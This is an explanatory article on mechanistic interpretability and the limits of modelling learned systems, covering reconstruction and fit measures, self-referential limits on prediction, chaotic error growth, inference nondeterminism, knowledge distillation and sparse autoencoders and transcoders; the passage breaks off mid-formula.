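# Why studying and simulating a learned system often fails to explain its behaviour

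## What it means to match a learned system against a model of it

A learned system gets its internal workings from training or development, not from a written design. Artificial neural networks are learned systems, and brains largely are too. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody chooses their values or records what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a trained network to try to work out how it produces its behaviour, and systems neuroscientists attempt something similar for brains. In both fields, researchers often build a model to reproduce all or part of the system and check how closely the two agree. They can agree in several ways, some of which reveal much less about the mechanism than others.

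### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, a list of numbers that may have thousands of entries, and the model starts by looking up the vector for every token in the text.

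These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe one transformer layer as two additions. In simplified notation:

h_mid = h_in + Attention(h_in)

h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Here h_in stands for the vectors that enter the layer, one per token. The attention step moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so after any layer the running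 total (the "residual stream") equals the starting vectors plus everything the components have contributed so far. The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, giving probabilities that add up to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To produce longer text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the whole computation again.

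The network's activations at an internal point are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly and repeat the run as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

### Why a complete record is not an explanation

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that full access to a learned system is not enough to explain its behaviour. An image-recognition network takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define, and after training its owners have every weight and every elementary operation. Yet if someone asks how the network tells a cat from a dog, they can do little more than point at the weights.

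According to Lillicrap and Kording, a compact description is missing. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for the board game Go, where a short list of good rules leaves much of the skill unexplained. Researchers have compressed networks that classify everyday photographs, but not readily below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions are no easier for a person to read. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the cause lies more in the world than in the networks, because much of what a competent system has to store is particular facts. A short description that works may therefore not exist.

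*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic. It says that a satisfying description is not guaranteed, but that it seems reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a description could be a thousand times shorter than the weights of a large model and still be far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

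Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the problem on a system that engineers already understand, a chip from the family that powered the Apple I and the Atari game console. Earlier work had mapped the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections, and a simulator could reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulated chip. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and some removals stopped only a single game. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, and a particular game happens to depend on some of them. It would therefore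 be a mistake to conclude that a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The methods found real structure, but they did not recover the account that an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between registers and an arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording point out that most of the differences between a chip and a brain ought to make the chip easier to understand, because it is deterministic, small, and has one type of transistor. People also designed the chip with a tidy hierarchy, which a trained network may lack, so the chip is if anything an easier test of these methods.

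### Recording, rebuilding and comparing

Researchers usually record activity in the system, build a reconstructed model from the recordings, run the system and the model on the same inputs (preferably ones not used to build the model), and compare the two. The reconstructed model may be a smaller network that imitates the system's outputs, or a brain simulation built from a wiring diagram. For language models it is often a replacement model, in which sparse autoencoders or transcoders replace some of the original parts. These networks compute their output from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary.

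Researchers can compare the outputs of the system and the model, or check whether the model's activations match those recorded from the system. They can also change an internal state in both and check whether the effects are the same.

A model can match a learned system in some respects but not others, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a network adds two numbers using two hidden units, which are internal points between input and output. Unit 1 holds the first number, unit 2 holds the second, and the output is their sum. Two reconstructed models compute the same sum differently. In the recoded adder, unit 1 holds the sum, unit 2 holds the first number, and the output copies unit 1. In the bypass adder, the hidden units hold the same values as in the original, but the output is computed directly from the inputs through a separate connection and doesn't depend on those units. Given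 the inputs 3 and 2, all three networks output 5. Units 1 and 2 hold 3 and 2 in the original and the bypass adder, but 5 and 3 in the recoded adder.

| Network | Hidden units | Output | Output after setting unit 2 to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Recoded adder | 5, 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bypass adder | 3, 2 | 5 | 5 |

The networks give the same output for every pair of numbers, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart. The recoded adder fails the comparisons of internal states and interventions. The bypass adder matches perfectly on internal states and fails only the comparison of interventions.

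One could fairly argue that the recoded adder matches the original, because it holds the same information in a different arrangement. Subtracting its unit 2 from its unit 1 gives the second number. If the comparison allows this kind of translation, the internal states match, and so do the interventions, provided that the experimenter translates them too. (Setting the second number to zero means setting both units of the recoded adder to 3, and the output is then 3.) The verdict therefore depends on granularity, the level of detail of the comparison. Jonas and Kording borrow a scheme from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. All three adders solve the same problem. Whether the recoded adder follows the same procedure as the original depends on how much relabelling the comparison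 allows. No relabelling of hidden units can make the bypass adder match, because its hidden units do not affect the output.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how general the recoding problem is for networks of this type, which have two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. With weights W₁ into the hidden units and W₂ out of them, such a network computes W₂W₁x from an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x. The recoded adder is the case where Q has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that solved a classification task exactly while the hidden activations of the items traced the outline of an elephant. Networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different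 functions. For example, changing the original adder's output weights so that it subtracts would leave its hidden activations unchanged.

One condition removes most of a network's freedom in how it represents a task. Networks that have to withstand random disturbance of their weights can use only representations that reflect the task. Requiring networks to resist noisy inputs or perform well on new data does not have this effect. So similar internal states may be evidence of something beyond a shared function.

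In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out exactly how much each kind of access adds for some small networks. They built a recurrent network, in which signals can loop back, and a feed-forward chain, in which they cannot, with the same relation between input and output at a chosen delay. Experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay give no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit, even with a noisy sensor, gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

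Recordings also fail to distinguish some networks. In a related family of networks with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of the two units' reliabilities. Recordings of any length therefore cannot distinguish a pair with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 from a pair with 0.64 and 0.5, although a single intervention on one of the unrecorded units can.

In an interchange intervention, a common form of intervention on neural networks, the experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of some components with those from a different "donor" input, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. In the original adder, running 3 and 2 but taking unit 2 from a run on 1 and 7 gives 10. A study by He and colleagues applied the method to 30 recurrent networks that all tracked, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of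 ones. The study looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

### Two measures of fit

Real comparisons are rarely all-or-nothing, so researchers need to say how close a match is. For internal states the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

fraction unexplained = mean squared error ÷ variance

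The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the recorded activation and the reconstructed one, and the variance is the average squared distance between the recorded activation and its mean. Dividing the error by the variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained. If the variance is 100 and the mean squared error is 20, this fraction is 0.2, and the reconstruction explains the remaining 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, one that always returns the mean scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1.

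The measure gives most weight to whatever varies most, which need not be what matters for behaviour. For example, an activation might have two independent parts, one with variance 95 that nothing later in the network uses, and one with variance 5 that determines the answer. A reconstruction that copies the first part and drops the second leaves only 0.05 of the variance unexplained but destroys the behaviour. Milder cases occur in practice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a high-variance direction in a language model's activations. At any position after the first token, replacing its value with one from another input had almost no effect on the output.

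For outputs, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions. If P is the original model's next-word distribution and Q is the reconstructed model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln[P(w) ÷ Q(w)]

where the sum runs over all words w. Suppose that the original gives 0.8 to "Paris" and 0.2 to everything else, and the reconstruction gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.092. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms yield. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order matters: exchanging P and Q in this example gives about 0.105.

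Researchers often use the measure on a spliced network. They replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the rest of the original network run, and compute the divergence from the untouched model's output. They then average the divergence over many pieces of text, which can hide rare failures. A divergence of 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.005 nats to the mean.

A perfect score may also result from how researchers built the model. Shi and colleagues describe a type of replacement model that reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt because it adds an uninterpreted correction for whatever its readable parts miss. Neither measure tests the response to intervention unless someone intervenes and then recomputes the measure.

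### Explaining and predicting

A model can predict what a system will do without explaining how the system comes to do it. A good explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the behaviour. An exact copy of a network predicts its behaviour very well but explains nothing, since whatever was puzzling in the original is equally puzzling in the copy. Lillicrap and Kording allow that even a rough model of how people control their eye movements could be useful for predicting those movements, although it would leave out most of what the brain does.

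The two goals coincide again when the standard is higher. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a network's features, the directions in its activations that represent properties of the input, on six levels. A low level requires only that some decoder can read a property from the activations. A higher level, functional substitution, requires that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour. The top level requires an account that predicts how changes not used in fitting it would affect the network's internals and behaviour. The bypass adder would qualify as a substitute because it predicts every sum correctly, but it would fail at the top level because it gets the effect of damage wrong.

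A model can accurately predict how a system responds to interventions and still leave a question about the system's mechanism open. He and colleagues fitted surrogate networks to a system and used them to estimate its integrated information, a measure of how far the system's parts work as a whole. For some systems, this quantity jumps when the underlying probabilities change very slightly. Near such a jump, 1% of the fitted surrogates gave estimates that were off by more than 20%, even though each predicted the results of interventions to within 0.00004 nats. Such errors were rare, and integrated information is unusually sensitive to small changes, but nothing in the fit itself would have revealed them.

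As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. This is called Bonini's paradox, after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini. A map at a scale of one to one, for example, would be perfectly accurate but useless for finding the way. The simulated microprocessor is a nearly pure example, since it reproduced every transistor and was as hard for Jonas and Kording to understand as the chip itself.

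The paradox is a tendency with exceptions. Physicists predict the behaviour of a gas from its temperature and pressure without following the molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be simplified in this way for complex tasks, because the molecules of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole history. Whether trained networks are more like the gas or the brain in this respect is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from one behaviour to another.

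### Using the system to study itself

Unlike chips and gases, language models produce text, so researchers can use them to help study themselves. Researchers can feed recorded activations into a copy of the model and have the copy describe their content in words. They can also ask the model directly to report on its own reasoning. The privileged access hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's unproven hypotheses, could justify both practices. It holds that a model, suitably prompted or trained, can use internal information that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour, and that this gives it an advantage in interpreting itself. One reason to take the idea seriously is that a copy has the machinery that normally operates on the recorded activations. But the copy's description is still an output, so researchers have to check it against those activations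 or the effects of an intervention, as they would with any other model of the system.

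## Why even a near-perfect copy can fail to predict the original

Running an exact copy of a network usually predicts what the network will do. This fails if the network receives the prediction and reacts to it, or if small differences between the two runs grow. Many supposed copies are actually student networks that learned to imitate the original, and a student can match the original's accuracy while giving different answers to particular inputs. Some of these obstacles are logical, so no engineering will remove them, but at least one has a known fix.

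### When the prediction reaches the system

The diagonal argument proves that no program can read the code of every other program and correctly predict whether it will output 0 or 1. Given any candidate, Predictor, the argument constructs a program on which Predictor fails.

1. Write a program called Contrary that contains Predictor and has access to its own code.
2. Have Contrary run Predictor on that code.
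3. If Predictor reports 0, Contrary outputs 1. If Predictor reports 1, Contrary outputs 0.
4. Either report is therefore wrong. If Predictor never finishes, it has made no prediction at all.

The name comes from a proof by Georg Cantor, who changed every entry on the diagonal of a table to produce a row that differs from every row in the table. A faster computer doesn't help. If Predictor works by simulation, it has to simulate Contrary, which runs Predictor, which simulates Contrary, and so on without end.

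Contrary doesn't need to contain Predictor if someone gives it the prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligence*, Ismael points out that anyone could write a deterministic program that takes a prediction of 0 or 1 and outputs the opposite. The program needs no free will or randomness. Suppose Predictor has to answer by noon and reports 0 whenever it is stuck. Contrary will then output 1, and anyone who knows the set-up can work this out in advance, as long as they don't give Contrary their conclusion.

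The laws governing Contrary fix its output completely, and an observer can predict that output if they don't tell Contrary the prediction. The argument shows only that nobody can announce a correct prediction to Contrary. It doesn't support the much stronger conclusion in a preprint by Takács, that scientific determinism contradicts itself because an all-knowing predictor cannot exist.

Most systems also differ from Contrary in that they don't make every announced prediction false. A system that chooses between 0 and 1 can respond to an announced prediction in four ways: it can always choose 0, always choose 1, choose the predicted number, or choose the other number. Only the last makes a correct announcement impossible. If the response varies smoothly with the prediction, a forecaster can often allow for it. Suppose that telling a patient "you will take p breaths a minute" causes the patient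 to take 12 + p/4 breaths. Announcing 12 would be wrong, because the patient would then take 15, but announcing 16 would be right, because 12 + 16/4 = 16.

### What Popper, MacKay, Breuer and Wolpert claim

Several philosophers and physicists have used self-reference to set limits on prediction, but under different assumptions and with different results.

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even a machine obeying classical physics cannot fully predict its own future. One of his arguments was that a machine that records a complete description of its own state changes that state by recording it, and then has to describe the change as well. A program can print its own code, but the code is usually much smaller than the full contents of the machine's memory. Popper also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He inferred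 that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to determine if the information it holds then is consistent. This assumes that the computer will try. If it returns an error message whenever it is given such a question, its response is easy to predict, so the argument from Gödel does not limit every machine.

In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined a scientist who can observe everything in a person's brain and writes a description for that person to read. If the description concerns the person's metabolism, reading it makes no difference. If it concerns breathing, the scientist can calculate the effect of reading it and adjust the description to account for that effect. MacKay thought this adjustment fails for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description changes the state it describes. The scientist may be right to believe the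 description as long as the person doesn't see it, but the person would be wrong to believe it. MacKay called such a description "logically indeterminate" for that person.

MacKay's argument works for a description of a person's brain as it is before they read the description. It is less convincing for a prediction of what they will do afterwards, because whether the prediction is correct depends on how they respond to it. Someone who tends to go along with predictions can make one true by believing it, and the argument does not rule out such cases.

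Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it changes deterministically or at random. For example, if an observer with four possible states shares a box with a two-position switch, the box has eight possible states. The observer has to hold its verdict in its own state, so it can give at most four verdicts. An outside observer with eight or more states could tell all eight apart.

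Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, used a diagonal argument to reach the similar conclusion that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Aerts assumed that the outcome of an observation is itself a property of the observer, and that an observer who can test for a property can also test for its absence by exchanging "yes" and "no". If an observer tests whether the outcome of that same test will be "no", neither answer is correct.

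The most general of these results comes from the physicist David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007), which starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe. It defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U. X(u) is the device's set-up in history u, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity if, for every question about whether it has a particular value, some set-up gives the right answer in every history with that set-up. The definition covers predicting, observing and remembering.

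Wolpert proved that for every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. Let Y(u) be the device's answer, either +1 or −1, and consider the question whose correct answer is −Y(u). To be right, the device would need Y(u) = −Y(u), which neither +1 nor −1 satisfies.

Such questions can look like ordinary physics. Suppose a computer will display its answer to a yes-or-no question at noon. Let H be the set of all states that the universe could be in at one o'clock, under the laws of physics, if the display reads "yes" at noon. The question is whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If the computer answers "yes", the universe will be inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", and the laws never lead two different states to the same later state, the universe will be outside H, so that answer is wrong too. Wolpert points out that the computer would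 fail even if its program contained the correct answer, because the failure lies in what it displays.

The result applies only when the device is part of the universe it answers questions about, and it rules out only guaranteed correctness. It holds even without chaos, quantum mechanics or a limit on computing power. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that it holds even for devices that cannot refer to themselves, since someone else can choose the question the device fails on. Each device therefore has questions it cannot answer reliably, but Wolpert also proved that for any given quantity there is some device that infers it.

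### Which limits apply to an outside observer

| Argument | Main assumption | Does it limit an outside observer? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | The program receives the prediction or can compute it | Only if the prediction reaches the program |
| Popper | The machine predicts its own future | No |
| MacKay | Believing the description changes the state described | Not if the observer keeps it private |
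| Breuer | The observer is part of the system measured | No |
| Aerts | The outcome is a property of the observer observed | No |
| Wolpert | The device is part of the universe and must never be wrong | Yes, for questions tied to its own answers |

A researcher who runs a network on an isolated computer and keeps the forecasts to themselves avoids nearly all of these limits. Wolpert's limit still applies, but it concerns questions such as what the researcher will write down, and these are rarely of interest. The other limits can apply if the network can read the forecasts, or if it has the same information as the forecaster and can work them out.

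A model that studies itself is in a weaker position. These arguments rule out complete and infallible self-knowledge, but the model may still be able to predict much of its own behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how often a language model correctly predicts its own answers.

### Prediction without shortcuts

A private, exact copy can still be useless for prediction if it takes as long to run as the original. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their state after n steps with much less work than running all n steps. His examples were cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and all the cells update at once by a rule that depends only on a cell's own value and those of its two neighbours.

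Some of these automata have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. A cell's value after 1,024 steps depends only on the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right. It is 1 if exactly one of them started as 1, and otherwise 0. Rule 110 looks equally simple: a cell becomes 0 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, and otherwise becomes 1. But Wolfram and others treat it as irreducible.

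Irreducibility affects outside observers as much as the system itself. It rules out a much shorter calculation that gives the same detailed answer, which is often what people hope to get from an explanation. A copy can still be accurate, and it can finish before the original if it runs on a faster computer.

Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that scientists seldom want the detailed answer. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that predicts the block values. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that converting the starting row to block values and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the full automaton and converting its final row.

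For example, under rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both neighbours are 1 now. We can group the cells into pairs and give a pair the value 1 only if both its cells are 1. After two steps, both cells in a pair are 1 exactly when that pair and the pairs on either side all began with the value 1. The pairs therefore follow rule 128 themselves, at half the speed. This description loses the difference between 10 and 00, but it still predicts the pairs' values exactly.

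Rule 128 was already easy to predict, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including some irreducible ones, and a few of the coarse automata were reducible. Even rule 110 becomes simple and predictable at a suitable level of description. This answers the claim that irreducible systems are beyond scientific prediction, but how useful the answer is depends on what someone wants to know. A description that gives every block the value 0 would pass the consistency test and be useless. A useful description of a learned system therefore has to be predictable and also preserve the behaviour in question.

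### How fast small errors grow

A copy may have the right rule but start from a slightly wrong state. In a chaotic system, a small error grows by a roughly constant factor per step on average until it is as large as the system allows. With λ as the growth rate,

error after n steps ≈ initial error × e^(λn)

Setting the error equal to the largest tolerable value and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon, the number of steps for which predictions remain useful:

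n ≈ ln(tolerance ÷ initial error) ÷ λ

The logistic map, a standard example, starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If x is written as sin²(πθ), the next value is 4 sin²(πθ)cos²(πθ), which equals sin²(2πθ). Each step therefore doubles θ and any error in it, so the growth rate λ is ln 2, or about 0.693. For an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of about 1, the horizon is ln(10¹⁰) ÷ ln 2, or about 33 steps.

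For example, an original that starts at 0.75 stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. A copy that starts 10⁻¹⁰ too high behaves as follows.

| Step | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.7500000001 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.7500001 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.7501 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.849 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.514 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

For 20 steps the copy looks almost perfect, but by step 33 it can't be used to predict the original. Even large improvements in measurement extend the prediction by relatively few steps. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds about ten steps, and making it ten billion times smaller only doubles the number of predictable steps.

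A slightly wrong rule has much the same effect as a slightly wrong starting point. If the copy makes a new error of size e at every step and all existing errors double each step, they can add up to e(2ⁿ − 1) after n steps. A single initial error of size e would grow to almost the same size, e × 2ⁿ. Errors can also build up from layer to layer when researchers replace parts of a language model with approximations. But in systems where λ is negative, unlike the logistic map example, errors shrink and an imperfect copy may follow the original indefinitely. Researchers therefore have to measure how fast errors grow in a particular network before they can apply the formula to it.

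### Why averages can survive when individual paths do not

The copy's values at late steps are useless for predicting the original's, but they may still show how often the original's values fall in a given range. In the logistic map, repeated doubling stretches any narrow range of θ until it covers the full range evenly. The value x = sin²(πθ) is below 0.25 for exactly one third of the range of θ, so for almost every starting value, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. The starting value 0.75 is a rare exception because the map leaves it unchanged. Two runs whose values no longer match after 33 steps will still have the same long-run fraction of values below 0.25.

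According to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air pressure remains predictable because it is an average over all of them.

Such averages still depend on having the right rule. Changing the 4 in the logistic map to 3.83, a difference of about 4%, makes almost every starting value eventually settle into a repeating cycle of three numbers. A copy with this error would get the long-run frequencies wrong as well. A copy that fails to predict the individual path can therefore still predict the statistics, but only if its overall behaviour is close enough to the original's.

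### Identical language models that write different text

Two runs of a language model with identical weights and prompts can produce different text. This is expected when the software draws each token at random. At a setting called temperature zero, however, it always takes the most probable token, so the text should be the same every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large model with openly available weights. At temperature zero, it generated 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 different texts among them, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

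The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

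Thinking Machines Lab argues that unpredictable timing on a graphics processor does not explain why the order of addition would change from one run to the next when a language model generates text. The common explanation is that the processor does many calculations in parallel, and they finish in a different order each time. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time, and the standard calculations in a language model don't add numbers in the order they arrive.

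The batch size changes with how busy the server is, because the server processes requests from several users together. When a batch is small, the software may split a long sum between several processor cores to keep them all working, whereas in a large batch each core may handle a whole sum by itself. A user's prompt therefore goes through slightly different arithmetic depending on how many other people are using the server.

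Tiny differences matter when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. A change in the last digit of either probability can reverse their order, and the chosen token then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Unlike in the logistic map, where error grows smoothly, two runs produce identical text until a near-tie leads them to choose different tokens, after which the texts can diverge completely.

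The fix is to compute every sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines Lab improved one part of it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the same cause and builds on the same fix for SGLang, another widely used program for running language models.

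The Feynman experiment used one prompt and one model, so its figures are not typical rates, but it does show how much a prediction's accuracy depends on its level of detail. Predicting the most common version of the whole text would have been right in 7.8% of runs. Predicting "Queens" at the point where the runs first diverged would have been right in 99.2%. Predicting only that the reply would place Feynman's birth in New York City would have been right every time, since Queens is part of the city.

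Small numerical differences can also matter during training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another calculates how to change the weights. The programs share the same weights, but their arithmetic may differ slightly. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in this way. Without a correction for the mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training, at about the time the KL divergence between the programs rose sharply. With a correction, the divergence stayed at about 0.001 apart from occasional spikes, and training went smoothly. When the arithmetic matched exactly, the divergence was zero and no correction was necessary.

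### Students that match the teacher's accuracy

In knowledge distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and needs less computation. A student that performs about as well as the teacher may still be a poor copy, because two networks can be similarly accurate and give different answers. Two image classifiers that are each right on 80 of 100 pictures could agree on all 100, or on only 60 if they make their mistakes on different pictures.

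In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues distinguished fidelity, how well the student matches the teacher's predictions, from generalisation, how well the student performs on new data of the same kind. They found that students could differ considerably from their teachers even when the students were large enough to match them perfectly. In one test, the teacher and student had the same network design, so the student could have copied the teacher's weights exactly. In this kind of self-distillation, a student that fails to match its teacher can perform better than the teacher on new data.

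Later studies found the same gap but differ on how much it matters for performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested whether a student with enough data and training will reproduce its teacher. It measured how often the two chose the same top answer across several datasets and amounts of training data. Agreement always fell short of 100%, but students that agreed more with their teachers also tended to gain more from distillation.

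*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined written answers to mathematics problems and instructions. It measured fidelity by overlap in wording and similarity of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Distillation brought the students closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but closeness correlated only weakly with performance, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The two findings may differ because the measures differ. Two written solutions can reach the same answer in very different words, whereas a classifier's top answer either matches or doesn't.

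Anyone who wants to use a student network to predict its teacher should measure agreement on individual inputs, especially those the teacher gets wrong. If both networks are 90% accurate, they must agree on at least 80% of inputs. The student could still fail to predict any of the teacher's errors, because it could answer all of those inputs correctly and make its own mistakes elsewhere.

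## How simplified replacements for language models are built, and how closely they match

A student network is no easier to understand than its teacher, so researchers who want an understandable model build a replacement model instead, usually by swapping the original model's MLPs for sparse networks. These networks never reproduce the MLPs' outputs perfectly, and their errors can add up across the language model's many layers.

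### Sparse autoencoders

An MLP's neurons, the entries of the vector between its two matrices, are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more properties to represent than it has neurons spreads each property across many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many properties.

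A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the properties again. From an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f is usually many times longer than x, and each of its entries is the strength of one feature. The matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, and the two b vectors are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

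‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a large number of recorded activations. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_dec have length 1, so the autoencoder can't dodge the penalty by combining small strengths with long directions.

For example, suppose that x is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild x from the first two features at strength 3 each, with a penalty of 6λ, or from the third feature alone at strength 4.24, with a penalty of 4.24λ. If activations along that diagonal are common because they represent one property of the text, training will tend to give the property its own dictionary entry, because the penalty is smaller with a single feature.

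The penalty also introduces a small, systematic error. With λ at 0.2, a strength of 4.14 for the third feature minimizes the training loss, because shrinking the strength to that value lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. This effect is called shrinkage. Some of a sparse autoencoder's error therefore comes from its training objective and would remain even if it had found all the right features.

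### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the network computed it. With one autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, the effect of an early feature on a later one still runs through the original neurons. A transcoder replaces that step. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its input x is what enters the MLP and its target y is what the MLP puts out:

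f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Once trained, the transcoder can stand in for the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at the AI company Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x_ℓ as the vector entering layer ℓ's MLP, the features at that layer have strengths

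a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

and the reconstruction of the MLP's output adds up contributions from all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The training objective is

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

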